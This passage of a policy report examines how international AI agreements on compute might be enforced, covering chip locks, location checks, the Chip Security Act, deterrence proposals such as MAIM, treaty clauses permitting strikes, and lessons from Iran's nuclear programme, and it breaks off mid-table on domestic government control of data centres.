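The United States and China have agreed to talk about the risks of AI, but the commitments reported so far don't include inspections, declared data centres or a limit on training. Presidents Trump and Xi met three times between May and November 2026. At their September summit in Washington, they agreed to set up a channel for discussing AI safety, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

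Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi said the two countries should communicate and coordinate more to guard against the risks of AI and keep it under human control, according to *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) in the Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times. On the same day, Trump said the United States opposed global regulation that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Trump could reject global rules and still accept a deal with China alone, but these statements don't suggest that either side is preparing to admit inspectors.

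Accounts of what the Shenzhen meeting achieved differ. According to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. China promised more cooperation on AI in its summary, and Washington had not yet published its own when The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* appeared. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported a broader agreement on safety, but gave no details to show whether it went any further.

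The dispute over chips makes a treaty harder to negotiate. Three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, the United States restricted Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips, and China's commerce ministry threatened to retaliate. The two leaders expected to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

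Scher and colleagues expect governments to work up to a treaty gradually. In their plan, the two countries would set up secure channels between senior officials, notify each other of very large training runs, and exchange confidential lists each year of their data centres' locations and computing capacity. Limits and inspections would come later. The September agreement covers roughly the first of those steps.

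Exchanging lists of data centres would be an easy next step, since satellites can already see the largest sites and naming them would reveal little. It would also make a false declaration riskier, because if China or the United States left a large site off its list, the other could discover the omission before either had accepted any limits. That risk would discourage governments from filling secret sites before a treaty begins, which is the kind of cheating inspectors would be least likely to catch afterwards.

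## Can chips be made useless to whoever seizes them?

Inspectors can raise the alarm when a government takes over a data centre, but the government still has working chips. Several research groups want to build locks into the chips so that whoever seized them could use them for only a few days, or not at all.

Remote locks have already disabled stolen farm machinery. In 2022 Russian soldiers took 27 machines worth almost $5 million from a John Deere dealer in occupied Melitopol, Ukraine, and drove some of them to Chechnya. CNN reported that May that the thieves couldn't start the harvesters because someone had locked them remotely. They were looking for experts to get around the locks, and could still sell the machines for parts. The locks made the harvesters less useful to the thieves but didn't prevent the theft, because a lock can deter only people who know about it.

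| Measure | What a seizer loses | When it takes effect | Available in 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licences that expire | Use of the chips | When the current licence runs out | No |
| Limits on linking chips | Large training runs | Immediately | Only through a site's cabling |
| Encrypted model weights | The model | When the chips restart without a key | Yes, in a basic form |
| Location checks | Secrecy about where the chips are | At the next check | Yes, on some newer chips |
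| Enclosures that react to tampering | Secrets stored in the chip | When someone breaks in | Not for AI chips |
| Approval by several states | Whatever needs the approval | When the last approval expires | No |

### Licences that run out

A licence for a chip would be a short message with an expiry date, signed with a cryptographic key that only the issuer holds. The chip would check the signature and stop working if no new licence arrived before the old one expired. The chip wouldn't need a permanent internet connection, because someone could bring the new licence to the site as a file.

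The expiry date matters because whoever seizes the chips controls the cables into the building and could block the command that a remote off switch needs. A licence runs out without any command. Koopmanschap and Barten found remote off switches in four of the eight treaty proposals they compared, and licences of this kind in three.

The longer each licence lasts, the more a seizer could do before the lock took effect. The table shows how much of a 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP training run the seizer could finish if the seizure came just after a renewal.

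| Length of licence | 100,000 H100s | Colossus 2 (1.1 million) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 2% | 19% |
| 7 days | 12% | All of it |
| 30 days | 52% | All of it |
| 90 days | All of it | All of it |

At the largest sites, a licence would have to expire in less than a week to stop such a run. With licences that short, a technical fault at the issuer could shut down every honest customer's chips within days.

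### Protecting the model

Another approach is to slow the links between chips, as the MIRI draft treaty would allow. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) gives the example of groups of 128 chips, with fast links inside each group and very slow links between groups. A single group of 128 H100s would need about 124 years to finish the run in the table. A seizer could rewire the site, but new cables wouldn't help if the speed limit were built into the chips themselves. Neither kind of limit stops a seizer from using a model that is already on the site.

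The owner can protect that model by encrypting its weights and keeping the key somewhere else. Before the owner's server sends the key, the chip must prove that it is genuine and running approved software, a check called attestation. The chip then decrypts the weights inside a protected area that the site's staff can't read. If the site is seized, the owner stops sending keys. Chips that have already loaded the model may keep running it, but they can't load it again after a restart.

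Nvidia already sells chips with this feature, under the name Confidential Computing. Scher and Thiergart warn that existing chips may not be secure enough against a well-resourced state. This is still probably the most useful lock for an owner who mainly worries that a seizer will run the model on the first day. It damages nothing, and the owner can restore service if the dispute ends.

### Checking where a chip is

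Location checks use a signal's travel time to limit how far away a chip could be. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes how a server at a known place sends a message and the chip replies with its authenticated identity. Light covers about 200 kilometres of optical fibre in a millisecond, so a chip whose reply arrives within one millisecond can't be more than 100 kilometres away.

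In practice, location checks are accurate to about 20 miles (32 kilometres) at best, according to a figure from CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, cited in Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). A check therefore can't reliably distinguish between neighbouring data centres. It also can't show who is using a chip.

A location check is a poor defence against a host state. If the United Arab Emirates took over Stargate UAE and left the chips where they were, they would all still pass. The check would be more useful if the seizer moved the chips. It could also support a licence, because the issuer could refuse to renew it for any chip that had moved.

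### Locks and time

All these measures rely on secrets inside the chip, such as the key it uses to prove its identity. Engineers can protect these secrets by putting the chip in an enclosure. A tamper-evident enclosure shows inspectors that someone has opened it, but this is little help once a government has expelled the inspectors. A stronger type erases the secrets or destroys the chip when someone breaks in. Banks have long used devices of this kind to guard payment keys.

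A state that holds seized chips for a long time still has the advantage. If it has good laboratories and thousands of identical chips, it can study them for years and ruin many in the process. The United States faced a similar problem in the early 1960s, when it began fitting coded locks to the nuclear weapons it kept in Europe, partly because officials worried that allied troops might take them. The designers accepted that long possession would favour whoever took the weapons, so the locks were meant to give someone time to recover them.

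Delaying the seizer is more useful with chips, because they become outdated so quickly. If the world's compute grows 2.5-fold a year, the seized site's share of the total falls by 37% during a six-month lock and by 60% during a one-year lock. In the earlier bargaining example, state A gained 25 from a successful grab. If locks reduced the value of what it took by 60%, it would gain 10, and a penalty slightly larger than 10 would be enough to deter it.

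Keeping the decryption key out of the data center entirely is safer than relying on a lock built into the hardware, because someone who captures only encrypted weights can't find the key by taking the hardware apart, however long they have. But no kind of lock deters a state that only wants to deprive a rival of the site.

### How close are strong locks?

Aarne, Fist and Withers estimated in 2024 that it would take two to five years to develop chip controls that could resist a capable state, though weaker versions might be ready within months. In 2025, MIRI researchers wrote on the website If Anyone Builds It that they knew of no significant progress since that estimate, so they thought development would still take two to five years. Getting the new chips into use might then take four more years. They thought adding controls to old chips could take only one or two years if someone was already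 tracking those chips.

These estimates assume a state that tampers in secret and would suffer badly if caught. A state that has openly seized a data centre doesn't need to hide its tampering, so the locks would have to be stronger to stop it. Two to five years is therefore probably too optimistic for this purpose.

As the industry grows, old chips without locks would make up a smaller share of the world's compute. If every new chip had a lock from a certain date, and the world's stock grew 2.5-fold a year, 60% of all compute would have locks after one year and 84% after two. But the old chips would keep working, and the world already has roughly 44 million H100-equivalents, enough for many large training runs at once.

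The tools Nvidia has released since 2025 can report on chips but not stop them. In December 2025 Nvidia described a monitoring service that customers could choose to install, which could not change how their chips ran. The service is now generally available under the name Fleet Intelligence. It can confirm that a chip is genuine and that nobody has altered its basic software, but Nvidia offers these checks only for its Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations, not for the older generation that includes the H100.

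Nvidia has since begun to make the service compulsory for some customers. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reports that cloud companies in the region have to join to get official partner status. On 30 November 2026 Nvidia said it would require the service for "neoclouds", companies that rent out AI chips, outside the United States. By then Fleet Intelligence covered over 100,000 chips, about 0.5% of the 20.2 million in Epoch AI's count. As Voltgrid News points out, Nvidia gave no start date and didn't explain what would happen to a company that refused.

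### The Chip Security Act

American lawmakers want to require tracking because smugglers have taken hundreds of thousands of AI chips into China. The Chip Security Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in May 2025, would mandate a way to check whether exported chips have gone to China or another forbidden destination.

The Act leaves the method open. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman 2026) quotes the text that a House committee passed in March 2026, which gives the Commerce Department up to a year after the Act becomes law to impose the requirement. The department could accept periodic audits at the customer's site instead of tracking by the chip. Rehman, who says she has no legal training, objects that "periodic" visits needn't be unannounced, so a customer could prepare for them.

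The Chip Security Act isn't designed to disable chips. *The Chip Security Act*, a supporters' guide from the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, quotes a clause saying the bill doesn't require "a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". Critics feared that such features would come later because the bill as introduced ordered officials to study them, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities*.

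By early December 2026 the Act was close to becoming law. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that congressional leaders had agreed to attach it, with few changes, to the annual defence bill. Both houses still had to pass that bill, as they have every year for half a century. The Act would help Washington notice if a host state moved its captured chips to China, but it would not stop the host from using them where they were.

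### Parts, software and staff

A data centre also depends on outsiders for repairs, but it can run for a long time without them. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, faults in the chips and their memory interrupted the run 220 times in 54 days. Even if every fault had ruined a chip, Meta would have lost only about 9% of its chips in a year at that rate. Withholding spare chips would therefore take effect much more slowly than South Korea's power cut at Kaesong. Software already installed also keeps working.

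Chip factories are easier to make useless than chips. Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, told CNN in 2022 that an invader could not operate the company's factories in Taiwan, because they need constant contact with foreign suppliers of materials, spare parts and software. In May 2024 Bloomberg reported, citing unnamed sources, that ASML and TSMC had ways to disable their most advanced machines if China invaded Taiwan. ASML had reportedly assured Dutch officials that it could do so remotely. No public test has shown whether this would work, but the machines need such frequent maintenance that they would probably soon stop without it.

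Governments already use maintenance as leverage in peacetime. The Match Act, another of the bills attached to the defence package, would originally have stopped companies such as ASML from servicing restricted machines in China. Eastland reports that lawmakers softened it, so the companies would need American permission to service them.

Disabling the machines in Taiwan would hurt everyone else as well. TSMC makes almost all advanced AI chips, so the world's compute would grow much more slowly. Captured chips would then keep their value for longer, because fewer new chips would outperform them. A plan that made Taiwan's factories less attractive to an invader could therefore make existing data centres elsewhere more attractive to seize.

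### Nvidia's and China's objections

In 2025 Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, rejected remote off switches in a post titled *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*. He argued that a hidden control in every chip would greatly help hackers, because a single flaw could affect hospital scanners, air-traffic radar and much else. He cited the Clipper Chip of 1993, an American government design for encrypted communication that let officials recover the keys. Researchers found serious flaws in it, and its existence made users distrust the products.

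The security risk is real, and it is greatest if one master key works on every chip. Restricting licences to large AI clusters would at least avoid putting hospitals at risk. Publishing the design would answer the complaint about secrecy, but anyone who stole the issuer's key could still cause enormous damage. Reber prefers optional software that the customer controls. That is reasonable against ordinary faults, but it offers no protection against a seizure, because whoever seized the chips would also control the software.

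In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, also questioned whether tracking is feasible, calling the Chip Security Act's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsored the Act, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could meet the requirements. Nvidia didn't confirm this, but its decision two weeks later to require Fleet Intelligence makes Foster's account more believable.

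The commercial objection, that buyers will turn to foreign chips without locks, may be harder to answer. In Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), a former congressman recalls voting in 1998 to put satellites under the same export rules as missiles. Foreign manufacturers responded by selling satellites with no American parts. He fears the same for AI chips, and notes that Huawei shipped 572,000 of them in China in the first half of 2026, up from more than 300,000 a year earlier. Export bans probably explain more of that growth than worries about tracking, since Chinese companies couldn't legally buy Nvidia's best chips. But a country that could choose freely would have a good reason to prefer chips that nobody abroad could lock.

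In July 2025 China's internet regulator demanded documents about an alleged backdoor in Nvidia's H20, a chip made for Chinese customers under American export rules, according to CPO Magazine's *Nvidia Denies Chinese Accusations of Backdoor “Kill Switch” in AI Chips*. Nvidia denied that any backdoor existed.

### Whoever holds the keys

If the locks worked perfectly and Nvidia issued the licences, the UAE would gain little by seizing a data centre, but the US government could order Nvidia to stop renewing licences for any country it wanted to punish. The power to seize compute would shift to the US government, which could deny compute to owners anywhere in the world without sending anyone. Reber compares an off switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for a customer's parking brake.

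If American keys controlled the 18% of the world's compute that is outside the United States and China, the US government could shut down about 90% of all compute, including what is on American soil. The locks would not constrain the US government, because it could order the key-holder to open them.

Defenders of locks have two good replies. First, whoever holds the key can stop the chips but can't use them, because they are still in someone else's building, so the key is less valuable than the site. Second, the United States can already cut off a country's supply of new chips. A lock would let it act faster and extend that power to chips the country had already paid for.

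If one country held the building and another held the key, neither could use the site without the other, but the one with more compute elsewhere could wait longer. If the first 200 megawatts at Stargate UAE went idle, the United States would hardly be affected, while the UAE would lose a large part of its compute. Other countries are therefore unlikely to accept American keys as a neutral safeguard.

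### Can states share the keys?

Cryptography can divide a key so that several holders must approve each licence. The flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG, is one design that could support this. It puts a secure processor next to the AI chip, inside an enclosure that destroys the chip if it detects tampering. The processor can record what is in the chip's memory and control which other chips the chip communicates with. If several states had to sign any change to the processor's rules, none could change them alone. Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then add it to existing chips, but no version is in general use yet.

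How well shared keys work depends on how many approvals a licence needs. Suppose five states each hold one share, and one of them seizes a site.

| Approvals needed to renew | Other states the seizer must persuade | States that together can cut anyone off |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 5 |
| 2 | 1 | 4 |
| 3 | 2 | 3 |
| 4 | 3 | 2 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 |

If a renewal needs only one approval, the seizer can renew its own licence. If it needs all five, any state can shut down all the others' chips by refusing. Requiring three of the five approvals avoids both problems, as long as no three states are close allies. This answers the key-holder objection better than a committee vote would, because a host can ignore a vote, but its chips would stop without the necessary signatures.

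An agreement between only the United States and China has no such middle option. Either one approval is enough, and each country can license its own chips, or both must approve, and each can switch off the other's. The threat of a shutdown might keep both countries to the agreement, but a serious quarrel could also stop the data centres that banks and hospitals in both countries depend on. Longer licences would give them time to settle the quarrel, but a country that cheated would have just as long to train a model.

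Adding other key-holders would help only if the United States and China trusted them. With three outside key-holders and a requirement for three approvals, the outsiders could together shut down both superpowers' chips. It is hard to think of three countries that both would accept in that role.

Shared keys also have to be stored somewhere. ICANN, which manages internet domain names, needs at least three of seven volunteers from different countries before it can use the master key that protects the domain-name system. The arrangement has worked since 2010, but the equipment is at two sites in the United States, where American police could seize it or keep the volunteers out. States sharing keys to AI chips could each store their own share on their own territory.

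Whoever makes the chips could still add a key that nobody else knows about. China would need to examine the designs of American chips and take apart a random sample before relying on them, and the United States would want to do the same with Huawei's. These checks would reveal commercial and military secrets, and finding nothing would not prove that the remaining chips had no hidden key.

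## Would the threat of retaliation make an agreement hold?

Locks and inspections can slow down a state that seizes compute, but they can't make it give the compute back. That depends on other governments, which can stop selling it chips, restrict its trade, or sabotage or bomb its data centres.

| Response | When it takes effect | Is it reversible? | Who must agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping chip supplies | The order takes days, but the effect builds over months | Yes | The few states that supply chips and chipmaking machines |
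| Sanctions | Usually after months or years | Yes | Each state for its own sanctions; for UN ones, nine Security Council members and no veto |
| Penalties that start automatically | On a date fixed in advance | Yes | Nobody, once a state has triggered them |
| Sabotage | Within hours, after long preparation | Partly, through repairs | One government |
| Air strikes | Within minutes, after days or weeks of preparation | No | One government, and any state whose bases it needs |

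Cutting off chips is the least dangerous of these. Hendrycks and Khoja think powerful states could block the supply of the best AI hardware for months or years (*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, 2025). But chips the seizer has already installed would keep working. A run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP would take 100,000 H100s 58 days, and in that time growth elsewhere would cut the seizer's share of the world's compute by only about 14%.

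An automatic penalty is more believable than one that governments must still debate, although it takes effect only as quickly as its timetable allows. In the bargaining example, where a seizure gained 25, a penalty with a 50% chance of being imposed had to exceed 50 to deter it. If making the penalty automatic raised that chance to 90%, a penalty of 28 would be enough.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

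In March 2025, Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, argued that states would threaten to sabotage a rival's bid for AI dominance even without a treaty. They called this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM.

One argument for deterrence concerns superintelligence, AI that far exceeds people at nearly all mental tasks. A state that built it and kept control might be able to disarm its rivals. If the state lost control, everyone would be in danger. Rivals would therefore have reason to stop the project in either case. They could start by secretly sabotaging a training run, then escalate to open cyberattacks and finally to physical attacks. A government that expected this would have less reason to race to build superintelligence.

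The name MAIM echoes mutual assured destruction, the Cold War situation in which either superpower could destroy the other even after being attacked. But under MAIM, states threaten to stop a project before it succeeds, rather than to retaliate after an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja compare this to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. They say the victim doesn't need to know who the saboteur was, because a government that expects sabotage from somebody has a reason to hold back.

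They want states to say in advance what would provoke them. Their main example is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research without human help. They also recommend inspections and warn against protecting data centres so heavily that rivals see it as a drastic escalation.

MAIM applies to a treaty party that expels the inspectors and starts an enormous training run. It has little relevance to a host state that takes over a foreign-owned data centre to run chatbots for its ministries. Anyone is unlikely to bomb the site over that, and the company that lost it would especially not want it destroyed.

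### Would rivals believe the threat?

Wildeford and Delaney's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* points out that a nuclear launch is unmistakable, while AI progress is gradual and hard to judge from outside. A country could automate its research a little at a time without giving its rivals an obvious moment to act. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* also concerns how little rivals can see.

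Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a threat can work without a precise limit. American generals have indicated that a destructive enough cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and no rival has used one to take down the American power grid. That is weak evidence, since a rival might have left the grid alone anyway. Hendrycks and Khoja also say that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. That is true, but it doesn't help a president who has to decide whether to attack on poor evidence. A treaty with inspections would help more, because the expulsion of inspectors is much easier to recognise than an intelligence recursion.

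Another objection is that sabotage may be a weak punishment. Three researchers at RAND, an American research institute, argued that a state that gives up its project loses about as much as one whose project is sabotaged. Suppose finishing is worth 100, trying uses resources worth 10, and the state has a 30% chance of finishing before anyone stops it. Trying is then worth 20 on average and giving up is worth nothing, so the state will try. To deter it, rivals would have to impose a further penalty whenever they stopped it. The same applies to seizing compute, since a state that risks only having to return what it took has little reason not to take it.

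Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM would be useful even if a state raced anyway. The state would have to spend money on protection, it might choose less risky methods, and its refusal to stop would reveal its intentions. This is a reasonable argument that MAIM could slow a race, but it doesn't show that the threat would prevent one.

Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, doubts that the United States or China could carry out a threat of retaliation against the other. He thinks neither could hit the hundreds of targets required in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Even a cyberattack could be very dangerous. Wildeford and Delaney note that the 2018 US nuclear policy left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack.

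China might attack anyway if it were frightened enough. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) argues that rivals might risk nuclear war to stop the United States from using its lead in AI to threaten their survival as states, which it calls "trampling". The threat of attack is therefore most believable when both sides are already close to war, which is a poor time to rely on it.

### Should data centres be easy to attack?

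RAND's newer proposals would protect AI projects from attack. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and prepare defences against AI-enabled weapons, whoever leads the race. Mazarr proposes hiding, dispersing and reinforcing AI facilities. He also proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI development.

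*Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that protecting AI projects could make a crisis worse. If the projects became very resistant to hackers and other saboteurs, rivals could threaten them only with missiles. Such protection could also undermine agreements on compute, because outsiders would be unable to disrupt a data centre after a government seized it.

The disagreement depends largely on how suddenly AI could give one country a decisive advantage. Mazarr expects progress to be gradual and uneven, so that no single moment would justify an attack. If he is right, slower penalties such as sanctions may be enough. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* says the opposing case needs a stage of AI progress that rivals can detect and interrupt in time. Its author, David Abecassis, worries that an intelligence recursion could be over in days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections expect it to take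 months to years. No intelligence recursion has been observed, so there is no record to settle how long one would take.

A race could also cause a war in which AI was not the immediate issue. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that a race would worsen existing tensions and make a crisis in the Taiwan Strait more likely to turn into war.

### A treaty that permits attacks

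Scher and colleagues include a similar threat in their draft treaty. Article XII lets any party take "protective actions" if there is credible evidence that someone is developing superintelligence in breach of the treaty, or is about to. The target can be a state that never joined. The permitted actions include cyberattacks, seizing chip clusters, and destroying hardware with military force.

These actions are meant as a last resort. Except in an emergency, a party should first try trade restrictions, asset freezes, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. Any action must be necessary and proportionate, and the state that takes it must publish a statement naming the targets and the conditions for stopping. The state may not annex or permanently occupy territory, change a government or extract resources. The other parties promise not to retaliate against actions that follow these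 rules, and the Executive Council reviews each action.

The draft lets one government act alone because a vote could take too long. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that similar agreements often leave the threat of such action unstated, but they think an explicit clause deters better and lets the treaty limit what states may do. They add that no agreement can stop a state from doing what it thinks its security requires.

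The legal argument is weaker than the practical one. The draft relies on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, but the violator hasn't attacked anyone, a problem American negotiators noticed in 1946. A treaty also can't take away the rights of a country that hasn't signed it. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) raises the unsettled question of whether AI companies and scientists would be lawful targets in a war if their AI was helping one side to fight.

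### What happened in Iran

Other governments have used almost every response in the table against Iran's nuclear programme. The Security Council first imposed sanctions in December 2006. Over the next eight years, Iran increased its centrifuges from a few hundred to about 19,000. Scher and colleagues also cite Stuxnet, a cyberweapon reportedly built by the United States and Israel. It destroyed many centrifuges around 2010, but Iran replaced them.

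Under a 2015 agreement, Iran accepted strict limits and close inspection in return for relief from most sanctions. It also included an automatic penalty known as "snapback". Any country in the deal could report a serious breach by Iran to the Security Council. The old UN sanctions would then return after 30 days unless the Council passed a resolution to keep them lifted, which any permanent member could veto. The veto, which Baruch had wanted to remove in 1946, therefore helped the countries that wanted to punish a violation.

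The penalty still depended on a state choosing to trigger it. The United States left the deal in 2018, and Iran began exceeding the limits in 2019. When the United States tried to trigger snapback in 2020, most Council members said it had given up that right by leaving. Britain, France and Germany triggered snapback on 28 August 2025, and the sanctions returned a month later, about three weeks before the option to restore them would have expired. Russia and China refused to recognise the restored sanctions. An automatic penalty can therefore avoid a veto, but states can still refuse to apply it.

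By then Israel and the United States had already attacked Iran's nuclear sites. Israel began bombing on 13 June 2025, and American aircraft joined nine days later. The Pentagon estimated that the strikes had set the programme back by up to two years, while an early American intelligence assessment had suggested only a few months.

The inspectors lost track of Iran's most highly enriched uranium. The IAEA estimated that Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60% when the bombing began. That would be enough for around ten bombs if Iran enriched it further. Iran suspended cooperation in July, and the inspectors left. Some later returned and visited undamaged sites, but Iran kept them out of the bombed ones. By November the agency could no longer say how much of the uranium remained or where it was.

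The United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February 2026, in a larger campaign with aims beyond the nuclear programme. Bombs can bury enriched uranium, but inspectors still have to go in to locate and measure all of it.

Something similar had happened in Iraq. UN weapons inspectors left just before American and British aircraft bombed the country for four days in December 1998, and they did not return until November 2002. Scher and colleagues cite that bombing as a precedent for protective actions, but it also shows that inspections can stop for years afterwards.

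Iran came close to building a nuclear bomb despite threats of attack. But American intelligence agencies still judged in March 2025 that it was not building one, and fear of attack may have been one reason.

Strikes might delay an AI project more effectively than a nuclear programme. Iran built its Fordow enrichment plant inside a mountain, but AI data centres are too large and hot to put underground easily, as Hendrycks and Khoja point out. A two-year delay would also be a bigger setback, because the world's compute grows so quickly. But model weights are easier to hide than uranium, since they fit on a few disks and an owner can make any number of copies.

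### Acting before the seizer benefits

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) uses a simple model to show why the order of events matters. Suppose a state is considering a nuclear first strike. In the model, the strike destroys the enemy's ability to retaliate with probability π. If it fails, retaliation costs the attacker D. The attempt also costs I whatever happens. Attacking pays only if the prize is worth more than

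V* = (I + (1 − π)D) / π

Suppose π is 0.5, I is 10 and D is 1,000. The prize would have to be worth more than 1,020. If the enemy couldn't retaliate, D would be zero and a prize of just over 20 would be enough, so nearly all the deterrence in this example comes from the threat of retaliation.

The paper argues that the threat of retaliation would disappear in a race to AGI because the winner would dominate its rivals too completely for them to retaliate, so they would have to act before the winner finished. This is probably too strong for the first generation of such AI. Wildeford and Delaney think states could protect their nuclear forces well enough to keep a credible threat of retaliation. But even if the advantage is smaller, once the state that seized the compute has finished its training run and copied the model, a penalty can hurt that state without undoing its gain.

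The snapback of sanctions on Iran took 30 days. On that timetable, sanctions would start about halfway through the 58-day training run, and Colossus 2 could have finished a run of the same size more than three weeks earlier. The sanctions would then take more time to do any damage. The only responses that could interrupt work at a site like Colossus 2 are locks on the chips, sabotage and air strikes, and of these only the locks are easy to reverse. A treaty that keeps sites small or their links slow would leave more time for safer responses.

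### Punishing the strongest state

The 2015 Iran nuclear deal included a way to restore UN sanctions on Iran, but no equivalent penalty for the United States. When the United States left the deal and restored its own sanctions, Iran's remedy was to stop meeting its own commitments. European governments wanted trade with Iran to continue, but large European companies pulled out because they feared losing access to American customers and banks.

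An agreement on compute would have the same problem. Taiwan and the Netherlands could stop supplying the United States with chips and chipmaking machines, but both rely on it for protection, and American companies already own most of the world's chips. A strike on American soil would risk nuclear war, so the attacks on Iran are little guide to what governments would do to a nuclear power. North Korea has faced heavy sanctions since its first nuclear test, but nobody has bombed its nuclear sites.

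The draft treaty's Executive Council wouldn't help much either. It could call for sanctions after finding that a party had broken the treaty, but it decides by consensus, so the United States and China could each block a finding against themselves. An earlier version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* from If Anyone Builds It, would have had a council of 15 states that decided most matters by majority. That council could have ruled against the United States, but this would have made the United States less likely to join.

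A country can successfully pressure even a very strong state if it controls something that state needs. In October 2025 China announced broad new export controls on rare earths, metals that American manufacturers need for magnets and electronics. Three weeks later, under a truce, China suspended the new controls for a year and the United States lowered some tariffs. China could act without anyone else's consent, but smaller countries can rarely apply such pressure alone, so an agreement would protect them best if it committed several suppliers to act together.

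### When a right to strike becomes a pretext

A clause that allows states to attack violators could also help a state that wants to seize compute. In 2003 the United States and Britain invaded Iraq, saying it had kept banned weapons and that earlier UN resolutions already authorised force. They found no stockpiles, but their occupation authority governed Iraq until June 2004 and controlled its oil revenue. The two governments may have believed their own claims, so a clause like this can cause harm even when nobody is lying. Russia cited Article 51 of the UN Charter, which covers self-defence, when it invaded Ukraine in 2022.

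Article XII is meant to prevent this by banning annexation and permanent occupation. But a state that wants chips doesn't need to keep the land. Suppose the United States claimed that a data centre in another country was breaking the treaty, sent troops to seize its chips and took them home. It would have decided for itself that the evidence was credible. Article XII has no explicit rule on who keeps seized chips. The ban on extracting resources might cover them, but the United States could block a finding against itself in the Executive Council. Other parties would have promised not to retaliate against a justified action, and nobody could rule authoritatively that this one was unjustified.

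The earlier version has a different weakness, because it treats any unauthorised AI development above its limits as aimed at superintelligence. Many existing models exceed the main limit, so a state looking for an excuse would have little to prove.

The drafters could reduce the temptation by letting states disable chips but not keep them. An attacker that had to destroy the chips it captured, or hand them to the treaty's technical body, would gain no compute. The drafters could also make the promise not to retaliate depend on an independent finding that the evidence was sound. Neither change would stop a state that only wanted to weaken a rival, because destroying the rival's chips would achieve that.

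### What tripwires, shared staff and advance authority can repair

A tripwire force from several countries would make a response more likely, but would speed it up only if their governments had already agreed what to do. It would do little to restrain the United States or China, since neither is likely to let one in.

Shared staff can slow a seizer down, because a state that expels the engineers who run essential systems may need a while to replace them. Their presence also makes it harder to invent a violation, since people from several countries can say what the chips were doing. But a host can detain the staff instead of expelling them. In 1990 Iraq held hundreds of foreigners at sites it thought the United States and its allies might bomb. A government would be much less willing to attack a data centre if its own citizens were inside.

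Governments could save the most time by authorising a response before they need it. For example, the head of the technical body could certify that inspectors had been shut out of a site for 24 hours, which would stop chip deliveries and freeze agreed assets without a vote. The trigger should be a plain fact, because states can argue for weeks about whether a breach is serious. The parties could also deposit money with a neutral bank when they joined, so that nobody would have to find and freeze a violator's assets later.

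National governments would also need to prepare. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, says that deterring attacks on American AI involves several agencies with different powers, which need clear ways to coordinate. Congress could require export bans to start automatically, but its sanctions laws usually let the president waive the penalties, and a president might do so for an ally.

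Authorizing penalties in advance makes sense when governments can reverse them, as they can lift a mistaken export ban the next day. Authorizing air strikes in advance is far more dangerous, because a false report could start a war before anyone had checked it, and a state that wanted an excuse to attack could easily produce such a report itself.

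## What if a government takes over the compute in its own country?

Threats of retaliation are least useful against a government that takes over compute on its own territory. No treaty forbids this, and few countries could punish the United States, which hosts most of the world's compute. The US government would have to be restrained mostly by American law and by the officials, judges and engineers needed to carry out its orders.

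### From priority orders to nationalisation

A government can control a data centre without owning it.

| Measure | Who runs the site | What the government decides | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting | The company | Nothing yet, but it learns what the company is doing | American rules of 2023 for developers of powerful models |
| Licensing | The company | Who may use a model or buy chips | Limits on foreign access to Claude Fable 5 in 2026 |
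| Priority orders | The company | Which customers come first | Food and water contracts after Hurricane Maria in 2017 |
| Custody | The government, often through the company's managers | How the site operates | American steel mills in 1952 |
| Nationalisation | The government | Everything | British coal mines in 1947 |

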